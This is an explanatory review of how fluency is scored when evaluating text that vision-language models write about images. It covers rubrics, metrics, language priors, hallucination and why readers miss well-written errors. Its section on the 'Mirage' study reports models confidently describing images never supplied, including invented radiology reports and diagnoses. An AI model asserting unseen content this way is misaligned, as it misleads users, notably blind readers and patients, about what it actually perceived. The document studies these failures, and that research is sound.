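# Fluency as a criterion for judging text that vision-language models write about images

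## Fluency, visual grounding and how generated text is scored

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text's wording is, regardless of whether the text is true. Researchers score it alongside other qualities when they evaluate vision-language models, which take an image, usually with some text, and produce text. A description can score well for fluency even if it makes a serious mistake about the image. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a photo of an otter with two frisbees, which the captioning model Up-Down described as "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground". Under their scoring scheme, THumB, they took no points off for fluency because the sentence is correct English. They gave it 3 out of 5 for precision (accuracy) because the animal is not a dog and there are two frisbees. Another model, VinVL-base,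 wrote "A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees", which got full marks for precision but lost a tenth of a point for fluency because of "A otter".

### Models, tasks and terms

A captioning model typically combines a visual encoder, which turns the image into numbers, with a language model, which writes the text (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*). Captioning means describing the whole image, but vision-language models have other uses. Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024, *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*) collected human ratings in a dataset called MMHE, which also covers answering questions about a picture (visual question answering), interpreting documents such as scanned pages, and writing a phrase that picks out one marked object from the others. They expected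 different qualities to matter in each task, such as completeness when picking out an object, and correctness and brevity when answering a question.

Correctness is how accurately the text describes the image, and completeness is how much of the important content it covers. Kasai and colleagues call these precision and recall. To show why both are needed, they use the caption "there is something on something", which scores 5 for precision but 1 for recall. They also avoid penalizing the same mistake twice. Before scoring the otter caption for recall, they mentally corrected the dog to an otter and the one frisbee to two, and therefore gave it 4.

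Hallucination is text that states something the image does not support. The dog is a hallucination in this broad sense, but Kasai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for objects that correspond to nothing in the picture, such as a table under a plate of broccoli. An unsupported statement is also not necessarily false. They gave a precision score of 4 to a caption that said a girl was sitting on a couch when the photo left it unclear whether she was.

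Text is visually grounded when what it says depends on what the image shows. (Elsewhere in computer vision, "visual grounding" often means drawing a box around the object that some words refer to.) Grounding differs from correctness because a model can be right by luck. Double-decker buses are typically red, so a model that writes "a red double-decker bus" may get the colour right without taking it from the photo.

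### What different rubrics count as fluency

Most definitions of fluency exclude truth, but they differ more in what they include. At the narrow end, *You Only Look Multiple Times* (2026) has a model rate video captions from 1 (a list of words or broken fragments) to 5 (fluent and natural sentences), with the scores in between based almost entirely on errors of English. *VIGOR* (2026) defines a fluent caption as grammatical and coherent. Oi and colleagues define fluency as grammatical accuracy and natural flow, and score clarity and conciseness separately. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a much broader checklist of language quality: grammatical errors, repetition, incoherence, sentences that break off, and phrasing that is correct but awkward or robotic.

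Kasai and colleagues give the example caption "A display case of donuts and doughnuts" and deduct half a point from its fluency for duplication. On the scale in *You Only Look Multiple Times*, it would probably score 5 because it has no grammatical errors. Oi and colleagues would have more reason to mark it down for conciseness than for fluency, and it would count as a repetition on the checklist. Fluency scores from two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when both use a scale from 1 to 5.

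A project's definition of fluency sometimes differs from its instructions to raters. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) includes coherence, redundancy and unnecessary phrases in its definition. Its instructions to raters mention naturalness and grammar, and the score levels are based mostly on the number of errors, with a 5 for a caption that has at most one. A rater could follow those instructions faithfully and still give a rambling caption a high score.

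Fluency can also be scored as part of another criterion. The judging prompt in *RubiCap* (2026) includes it under "clarity", which covers grammar and good writing but also whether the caption is specific, and specificity is partly a matter of content. Even the careful rubric by Kasai and colleagues does not fully separate fluency from meaning. It deducts 0.1 for an error that a grammar-correction program could easily fix, but 0.5 for a misspelling that misleads, such as "good" for "goose".

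### Ways of scoring

The most direct method is to have people rate each text, commonly on a five-point scale for each criterion. In the THumB study, four of the authors did all the rating, with a second person checking the first one's scores. Matsuda and colleagues recruited 1,020 people through a crowdsourcing site, had at least three of them rate each caption, and took the average. They discarded responses that were too quick or that kept repeating one score. Excluding repeated scores is slightly awkward for fluency, because a careful rater may have good reason to give the same score many times. Oi and colleagues used five experts, three for each text, after finding it hard to get crowd workers to stick to the wording of the scales.

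People can instead compare two captions for the same image, without knowing where either came from, and pick the better one. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues reviewed 314 captioning papers in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* and found this to be the most common form of human evaluation, slightly more common than rating scales. Oi and colleagues found it difficult to define what an overall score of 3 or 4 would mean, so they had their experts judge overall quality by choosing the best of three texts. This avoids the problem of defining scores, but it doesn't show whether the wording or the facts decided the choice.

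Only 94 of the 314 papers used human evaluation at all. Mostly, programs do the scoring.

A reference-based metric compares the text with texts that people wrote for the same image. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many of the text's words and short word sequences also occur in the human-written ones, and penalises texts that are too short. CIDEr is similar but gives more weight to informative sequences than to common ones. SPICE converts each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and compares the graphs. None of the three uses the image. Scoring captions by the proportion of single words that match can rank a false caption higher than one that names the right animal. If the human-written caption is "an otter playing with two frisbees on the ground", the caption about the dog shares five of its nine words with it ("playing", "with", "on", "the", "ground"),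 while the caption that correctly names the otter shares five of its eleven. The real metrics are more elaborate than this and usually have several human captions to compare with.

A reference-free metric scores the caption against the image, without using human-written texts. The best known is CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, to convert the image and the caption into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and measures how similar their directions are. Other metrics use only the caption. Berger and colleagues list several papers that estimate fluency by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model.

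The newest approach is the model judge, a language or vision-language model that researchers prompt to score another model's text. HarmonicEval, built by Oi and colleagues, gives GPT-4o the image and the text with a separate prompt for each criterion. It then averages the digits GPT-4o could return, weighted by their probabilities, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 give a score of 4.4. Other judges work without the image. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a language model receives a caption and a list of facts, and marks each fact as passed or failed. If the list requires a red car, a caption that says only "a car is parked" fails on that fact. The language-quality judge in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* also sees only the caption, which fits the definition of fluency exactly, so it should find no fault with a caption that is well written but false.

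### Checking a metric against people

A metric is useful only if it ranks texts roughly as people do. To find out, researchers run it on texts that people have already rated and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. A common choice is Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of texts and ignores how far apart the scores are. If *C* is the number of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *n* the number of texts, then in its simplest form

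τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when every pair agrees and −1 when every pair is reversed. Three captions of the otter photo make three pairs. The precision ratings below come from Kasai and colleagues, and the metric's scores are invented for the example.

| Caption | Human rating (precision) | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees | 5 | 0.80 |
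| A small animal laying on a rock with three frisbees | 4 | 0.60 |
| A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground | 3 | 0.70 |

The metric ranks the otter caption above the other two, as the people did. It also ranks the dog caption above the small animal caption, but the people ranked those two in the opposite order. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Papers usually multiply the figure by 100. On Flickr8k-Expert, an older set of rated captions, Sarto and colleagues report 30.8 for BLEU and 51.2 for CLIPScore. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that BLEU ranked about 65 of every 100 pairs the same way people did, and CLIPScore about 76.

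There are always ties, however. The captions about the dog and the small animal both have a fluency penalty of zero, so there is no human ranking of the two for a metric to match or contradict. The variants tau-b and tau-c adjust the denominator, tau-b for the number of tied pairs and tau-c for the number of distinct levels on the scale. No adjustment helps if people gave every text the same score, because then there is no human ranking at all. A high tau with ratings of correctness is also no evidence that a metric measures fluency.

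### Where the criterion came from

The practice of scoring fluency separately predates vision-language models and comes from machine translation. Evaluators there paired it with adequacy, the amount of the original meaning that a translation conveys. *MT Evaluation* (2001) describes tests of both measures that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 1992 and 1994. The Linguistic Data Consortium later wrote a pair of five-point scales for the annual evaluations of the US standards agency NIST. According to *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), scoring on these two scales was by then the most widely used method for human evaluation of translations.

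| Score | Adequacy: how much of the meaning is there | Fluency: how good the English is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless |
| 4 | Most | Good |
| 3 | Much | Non-native |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Raters used two scales because a translation could be badly worded and still contain all the information. Systems of the time often produced badly worded text. Given a German sentence on whether the US could keep up its occupation of Iraq, one system produced a question that began "Can the US their occupation sustained", while another wrote an almost normal English sentence. A fluency score separates systems whose outputs differ that much.

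Fluency and adequacy were designed as separate scales, but Callison-Burch and colleagues found that people's scores on the two were highly correlated, and suspected that the distinction might be false. Raters also agreed poorly with one another. Two people gave the same translation the same fluency score 40% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and agreed slightly less often on adequacy. They agreed more often when they only had to rank translations, and the yearly workshop made ranking its standard method from 2008.

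Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, explain the correlation more specifically. Raters cannot get much meaning out of a badly broken sentence, so they give it a low score for adequacy too. And a translation that conveys the full meaning has to be nearly fluent, since small changes in word order or word endings can alter the sense. Both reasons seem right, but they explain only why bad wording loses meaning. They give no reason to expect a well-formed sentence to be true, and well-formed sentences are common in image captioning. Kasai and colleagues also started with a five-point fluency scale, but dropped it when they found that most captions from modern models were highly fluent.

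## How models write fluent text about images they misread or never received

Modern models write well even when they misread the image, because most of the words in a sentence depend very little on it. A visual encoder turns the image into numbers, and the model processes these together with the user's request to give every possible next word (strictly, token, which can be part of a word) a probability. It adds one of the likelier words, recalculates the probabilities with that word included, and repeats this until the text is complete. The probability of a whole caption is the probability of the first word given the image, times that of the second word given the image and the first word, and so on.

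*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that a model gave to each word of a caption with and without the image. Prepositions and conjunctions were about as predictable either way, as was the end of "peanut butter" once the text had reached "Peanut bu". The image made a large difference mainly for words describing objects and their attributes, the words that determine whether a description is true. Developers have often trained the language model on text before attaching the image encoder, so the model can write grammatically before it processes its first image.

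### The language prior

A simple identity separates the part of a caption's probability that comes from the wording from the part that comes from the image:

log p(text | image) = log p(text) + log [p(text | image) / p(text)]

The first term on the right is the language prior, which is high for likely wording whatever the image shows. Only the second term depends on the image. It is positive if the image makes the text more probable, negative if the image makes the text less probable, and always zero for a model that ignores images completely.

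Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The ___ is playing with a frisbee", and the photo shows an otter. Sentences about dogs and frisbees are common, so let the prior be 0.6 for "dog" and 0.001 for "otter". The image favours "otter" by 100 to 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | "dog" | "otter" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language prior | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 to 1 for "dog" |
| Relative support from the image | 1 | 100 | 100 to 1 for "otter" |
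| Product | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 to 1 for "dog" |

In natural log odds, the prior favors "dog" over "otter" by 6.4 and the image favors "otter" by 4.6, so "dog" stays ahead by 1.8. The model will usually write "dog" despite strong visual evidence for an otter, and the sentence will be as fluent as one that says "otter".

The prior keeps the grammar right, but it also favours familiar content over unusual content, so a visual mistake can come out as a natural sentence. This preference can also help when an image is unclear. If the photo were too dark to make out the animal, "dog" would be the sensible guess.

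Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often the prior alone picks out the right caption. They gave the model BLIP a photo and several captions, only one of them right, and selected the caption BLIP rated most probable. To estimate the prior, they replaced the photo with random noise. On the ARO-Flickr benchmark, the wrong captions are scrambled versions of the right one, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". Random guessing would score 20%, but BLIP scored 99.1% with only noise as its image. CLIP, given the photos, scored 60%.

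Their comparison also included a program that scores only grammar, which can identify the true caption only if the false ones are badly written. It got 76.3% on ARO-Flickr but exactly 50%, which is chance, on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose makers used ChatGPT to keep the wrong captions realistic.

Lin and colleagues then removed some or all of the prior by dividing:

score = p(text | image) / p(text)^α

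Setting α to 0 keeps the prior, and setting it to 1 removes it completely. The logarithm of the ratio at α = 1 is the image term of the identity, known in information theory as pointwise mutual information. On Winoground, a harder benchmark that gives credit only if a model picks the right caption for both of two paired images, full removal raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 36.3 to 44.3. On ARO-Flickr, it cut BLIP's score from 99.5 to 44.5, because the scrambled captions had been identified by the prior. On SugarCrepe, the best setting removed only part of the prior. These tests involve choosing from a list, which is easier than writing a caption, but they show that the prior can help or hurt depending on the wrong alternatives.

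### Subtracting the prior while the model writes

Other researchers have applied the same idea to each word as the model writes it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a method that runs the model with both the real image and a distorted copy, and favours words that become less probable with the distorted copy. This raised accuracy from 75.5% to 80.0% for Qwen-VL and from 70.6% to 75.1% for InstructBLIP on the "adversarial" version of POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

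LLaVA-1.5 gained only one point, from 75.1% to 76.1%. It found more of the objects that were there, but the share of its "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 27% to 29%. Both changes seem to come partly from the model answering "yes" more often. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) goes further and argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination.

The method that Favero and colleagues proposed, M3ID, follows the identity more directly. It adds an extra helping of the image term to the score of each possible word:

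score = log p(word | image) + *w* × log [p(word | image) / p(word)]

The weight *w* starts at zero and grows as the text gets longer. In the otter example, a weight of 1 counts the visual evidence twice, and "otter" wins by about 17 to 1. In an example from the M3ID paper, the ordinary model favoured "fridge" for a picture that contained a toaster, while M3ID favoured "toaster". With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, M3ID cut the percentage of hallucinated objects in captions by 25%.

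Subtracting the prior also penalises words such as "of", which are correct but need no image. M3ID therefore makes no correction when the model gives the next word a probability above a high threshold. This protects the grammar, but a mistaken "dog" would also go uncorrected if its probability were above the threshold.

### Reliance on the image in longer texts

M3ID increases its correction as a caption gets longer because Favero and colleagues found that the image's influence fades. As LLaVA's captions went on, the distance between the model's predictions with and without the image shrank, and the captions mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture.

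In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026), Liu, Wen and colleagues studied 100 captions from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and found that the influence of the image dropped steeply after about the first fifth of the caption. Objects that the model named after that point were roughly ten times as likely to be hallucinations. Visual contrastive decoding and a newer method, DeCo, kept the influence of the image somewhat higher but didn't stop the decline. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that comparing a model with an image-free version of itself also works less well late in a text. If the two versions make almost the same predictions by then, subtracting one from the other leaves little difference for the method to use.

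The model often had better information about the image than its captions suggested. Liu and colleagues prompted it to name any element of the image in one word or phrase, with no earlier text to build on, and recorded the probability it gave to each object from its captions. This probability was higher for a real object than for a hallucinated one 85% of the time, compared with 69% for the probability of the same words inside the caption.

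It is less clear that length itself causes hallucinations. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, confirmed that hallucinations tend to come late. In captions from six models, how far into the text an object first appeared was enough to rank a hallucinated object above a real one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations came much earlier, and position became a poor guide to which objects were hallucinated. Models normally start with large, prominent objects and leave the hard ones until later, so some of the late errors probably occur because the remaining objects are harder to describe.

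Weaker influence from the image isn't always a problem, either. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut off a model's direct access to the image partway through an answer and measured the loss in accuracy. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B reasoned step by step to count the objects of a given colour in a simple artificial scene. Cutting access after 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much as cutting it at the start, and cutting it after 64 lowered it very little.

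This resembles the fading in captions, but position was not the main factor. When the researchers supplied a text list of the objects and their colours, cutting access to the image data did no measurable harm at any point. A list without the colours did not prevent the harm. In a second task, they timed the cut according to what the model had already written. Cutting access before the model had stated the colours it needed lowered accuracy, and swapping in data from an image with a different count at that stage moved answers towards that count. Once the model had stated the colours, neither change had an observable effect.

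So the model needed the image until the relevant facts were in the text. Each new object in a caption requires facts that aren't in the text yet, which would explain why the image's fading influence goes with errors in captions but not in these counting answers. The two kinds of study are hard to compare more closely, because one measures changes in word probabilities and the other measures accuracy. The timed results also come from one model and artificial scenes.

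### Why training leaves the problem in place

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to use an image if the text already suggests the answer. The model's penalty for each training question depends on how improbable it made the right answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the smallest average penalty that any model could achieve with the smallest that a model could achieve without using images. The gap between them is

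I(answer; image | question) = average of log [p(answer | question, image) / p(answer | question)]

This is the image term from the identity, averaged over the training data.

Suppose that 95% of the buses in the training photos are red and the rest are blue. When asked for the colour, a model that ignores the photo and always gives "red" a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of 0.29 bits, compared with zero for a model that reads every photo perfectly. If the buses were evenly split, the penalty for ignoring the photo would be 1 bit. Training data also rarely include a question with a blank or unrelated image, so the model gets little practice in declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, when given such an image, the model answers as though it had the kind that usually accompanies the question.

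### Answers to questions with no image

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University tested this extreme case in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no image attached. One question was, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The team counted replies that did neither as "mirages".

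The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave these confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The researchers ran these tests through developer APIs. Replies in the ordinary chat apps acknowledged the missing image more often, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that difference.

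The models described the missing images in detail. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a properly formatted radiology report with no abnormal findings. Many other invented results were alarming. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image, and overall it reported diseases more often than normal results.

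They then ran four models on six established benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, with individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%. These figures don't correct for lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get about 20%. Counting only accuracy above that level, GPT-5.1 kept 52%, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require an image.

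The researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, it outperformed all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that the team found comparable to the genuine ones. This is evidence that the benchmark's questions contain exploitable patterns, but it is little evidence of skill in radiology. The model could learn those patterns from its 100,000 training examples, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked.

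Accuracy fell when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, the model did better in 23 subjects when they didn't mention the missing image, and worse in five. They think the model operates in two ways, and that it picks up on hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were present. They didn't examine its internal workings, and they describe this explanation as an inference that needs testing. The instruction to guess could also have made the model's answers more cautious.

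B-Clean, a proposed remedy, removes every question that any of the compared models can answer correctly without the image. On three benchmarks, this left 23 to 26% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The figure of 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which suggests a side effect of the filtering. Removing questions whose wording points to the right answer leaves a higher proportion whose wording points to a wrong one. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

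None of these numbers measures fluency, because nobody rated how well the replies were written. Benchmark accuracy without images shows how many answers a model can work out from the text of the questions. The study also doesn't establish that models ignore the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim this. The study is relevant to fluency because replies such as the X-ray report show that a model can write polished, specific prose about an image it never received.

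Later studies found similar behaviour in more models. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, reports mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models with blank images and wrong images and found rates of 45.0 to 88.2%. They then trained the models on examples where the correct response to such an image was to decline. Rates fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one, such as a different chest X-ray. The training also made models sometimes decline valid images, at rates of 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs of one model.

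When an image is present, it is harder to tell whether a model has used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone is not enough to tell, so it compares the model's responses with and without the image.

### How often recent models misdescribe images

When models do receive an image, their error rate depends heavily on what they have to write. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. Half were everyday photos from the MS-COCO collection, and half showed complicated social situations, mostly in film scenes. For a picture of a boy reacting to an injection, the oldest model, Up-Down, which had called the otter a dog, generated "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". The caption from a 2024 GPT-4 model described a medical professional giving a young patient an injection.

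Murlidaran and Eckstein looked for objects that a model failed to detect, misidentified, left out or made up. The four older models made many such errors, especially on the social scenes. The five newer ones, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none, but they sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people do. The researchers tested this by blacking out a third of the picture at a time. Relying on different parts doesn't in itself make a description false, and it had the smallest effect on how closely a description matched the best human one.

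This was a fairly easy test, though, because the newer models had to write one sentence about what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help explain it. Longer descriptions contain more errors. Chen and colleagues had models caption 5,000 MS-COCO photos and checked the captions with CHAIR, a program that compares the objects in a caption with those people have marked in the photo.

| Model | Share of the objects mentioned that were hallucinations |
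|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% |

The newer models do better than LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, but by much less than in the one-sentence test. These are small models with downloadable weights, so the figures don't show how GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 would do on long captions.

The exact percentages also depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues also used CHAIR and MS-COCO photos, but got 15.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 25.1% in the table. The newest model they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote captions that averaged 175 words. Only 9.9% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinations, but 35.6% of its captions contained at least one. Liu and colleagues cut that to 8.4% by having the model write several captions, discarding sentences with doubtful objects and merging the rest.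 But a combined measure of accuracy and coverage fell from 74.4 to 70.6, because the new captions left out more of the objects that were in the photos.

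## Why people miss visual errors in well-written text

The caption "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" gives no sign that the animal in the photo is an otter. To find the mistake, a reader has to look at the photo or already know what is in it. Blind readers can't look, many sighted readers don't, and paid raters overlook errors even when told to compare the text with the image. It is hard to tell how much good wording contributes, because people also miss errors for other reasons.

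### Readers who cannot see the image

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The participants tended to believe the captions even though the researchers had warned that a program wrote them and that some would be mistaken. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, the participants looked for a way to connect the two.

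In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman reasoned that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. Although she had said earlier that she only half trusted such captions and normally checked photos with her daughter before sharing them, she would probably have shared this one without checking.

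People also trusted particular descriptions more than AI descriptions in general in a study of newer models. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to rate how reliable AI image descriptions were in general, and the average was 4.56 out of 7. When the same people read single descriptions of particular images, their average rating was 5.78, even though the researchers had picked difficult images. The participants flagged about one doubtful claim for every two images.

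Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, had 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people judge answers to questions that blind people had asked about photos they took. The answers came from GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts. The sighted raters, who could see the photos, gave Gemini significantly lower marks for correctness than the other two. The blind or low-vision raters, who judged how likely each answer was to be correct, gave all three high marks, averaging 0.84 out of 1.

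In interviews, the blind raters said that detail made an answer more believable and uncertainty made it less believable. Answers from GPT-4V and the experts often mentioned that a photo was blurry. Gemini's answers seldom did, and raters trusted them even though they were short. This unfortunately rewards answers that leave out uncertainty, even though some of the photos were too poor to answer from. Gemini flagged only 14% of the questions that earlier annotators had marked as unanswerable.

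The best evidence on everyday use comes from a two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o and made 551 diary entries. The app's first description of a photo contained no errors 92% of the time. But of 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photo, the app answered 22% wrongly or partly wrongly and declined to answer another 11%. Questions about text had the most errors, including wrong cooking times and a medicine dose given as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

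Participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of the 446 completed surveys, typically when they had found out straight away that an answer was wrong. For example, the app told one man that his cheese had no visible mould, but a friend nearby could see some. Each rating covered a whole entry, including a first description that was usually right, so the average doesn't prove that people trusted the wrong answers. But it's hard to see how an error that nobody discovered could have lowered the rating.

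People can miss errors even when the output isn't fluent prose. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people tested a program that recognises objects, a much simpler task than writing a description. They knew they were looking for errors and could vary the viewpoint and background of their photos, but they found only half of the errors and did no better when they repeated the task.

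Garbled wording can help readers notice a mistake. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting With AI*, and several said they corrected garbled text so automatically that they barely noticed it any more. One had never heard of "Heetos" and concluded that the packet contained Cheetos. Another had used an app to read a work document dated "10/01", meaning January 10th, and the app produced a grammatical instruction to complete the paperwork by October 1st. Because that deadline was plausible, the wording gave no sign of a mistake.

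### Readers who could check but don't

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

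Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect on belief is better documented. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne et al., 2010) combined 51 studies and found that repeated statements seemed truer than new ones by roughly half a standard deviation. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is a skirt worn by Scots. Participants could have checked the claim against their memory, but often didn't.

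Other ways of changing processing fluency have had mixed results. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) reported that people found trivia less believable when spoken in a foreign accent, but Souza and Markman (2013) found no such effect. Some researchers hoped that hard-to-read fonts would make people think more carefully, but Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no benefit on reasoning problems. So awkward captions may not make readers check the picture.

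These experiments varied colour, repetition, accent or font, but not grammar. Good grammar probably makes text easier to process, but so does familiar content. "A dog playing with a frisbee" describes a more familiar scene than "an otter with two frisbees", however well either description is written. When a model makes a mistake because of its language prior, the familiarity that led to the mistake may therefore also make it easy to believe.

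Machine translation provides a more direct comparison between clumsy and false text. In their pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed people good translations mixed with clumsy ones that kept the meaning and fluent ones that got it wrong. The clumsy translations strongly reduced people's trust, while the misleading ones had much less effect. The study measured trust, not whether people noticed the errors, and someone might notice a wrong meaning without losing much trust.

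There is less evidence about sighted people reading captions with the image in front of them. Jiang, Dale and Lu (2025), in *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning*, had 192 students choose between a journalist's caption and one by GPT-4V for each of 136 news photos. When students saw only the photo, they chose the AI caption 53% of the time, close to chance. When both the students and the model had the accompanying article, the figure rose to 61%.

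The students tended to prefer longer captions and captions that matched the photo better according to CLIPScore. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 35% lower odds that a student would reject the caption, compared with 21% for CLIPScore. This is a correlation, and the longer captions may have contained more useful information. Jiang and colleagues asked the students to pick a caption as a journalist would, and didn't ask them to look for false statements, so the result indicates what attracts readers who could check the caption against the photo, but not how many errors they miss.

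### Raters who have instructions to compare text and image

Even paid raters, whose job is to check the text, can be swayed by the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality influences the ratings of others. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be independent judgements. Similarly, a rater who enjoys a well-written caption might give it a higher score for correctness than it deserves.

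Callison-Burch and colleagues found a close correlation between fluency and adequacy in 2007. A halo effect would produce such a correlation, but it is weak evidence of one because badly broken sentences also convey less meaning.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) ran a stronger test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and had crowd workers mark the errors in the answers. Changing the style can introduce new errors, so the researchers compared the crowd workers' marks with those of more expert annotators. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. The tasks were text-only, and assertiveness isn't the same as fluency, since a cautious answer can be grammatical too. But the study shows that style can affect ratings of factual accuracy.

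*CapArena*, by Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), contains the largest set of careful human judgements of detailed image captions. The researchers first asked annotators to score each caption from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content of the image, so annotators found it hard to choose a score and often disagreed. The researchers then showed them two captions at a time and asked which was better, allowing ties. They collected 6,522 votes on captions written by 14 models and by people.

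Under the guidelines, annotators were supposed to judge captions on precision (correctness) and informativeness (completeness). Fluency wasn't a criterion, and annotators were also supposed to disregard style and prefer the shorter of two equally informative captions. Descriptions of things clearly absent from the image "should be significantly penalized". One suggestion was to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired person.

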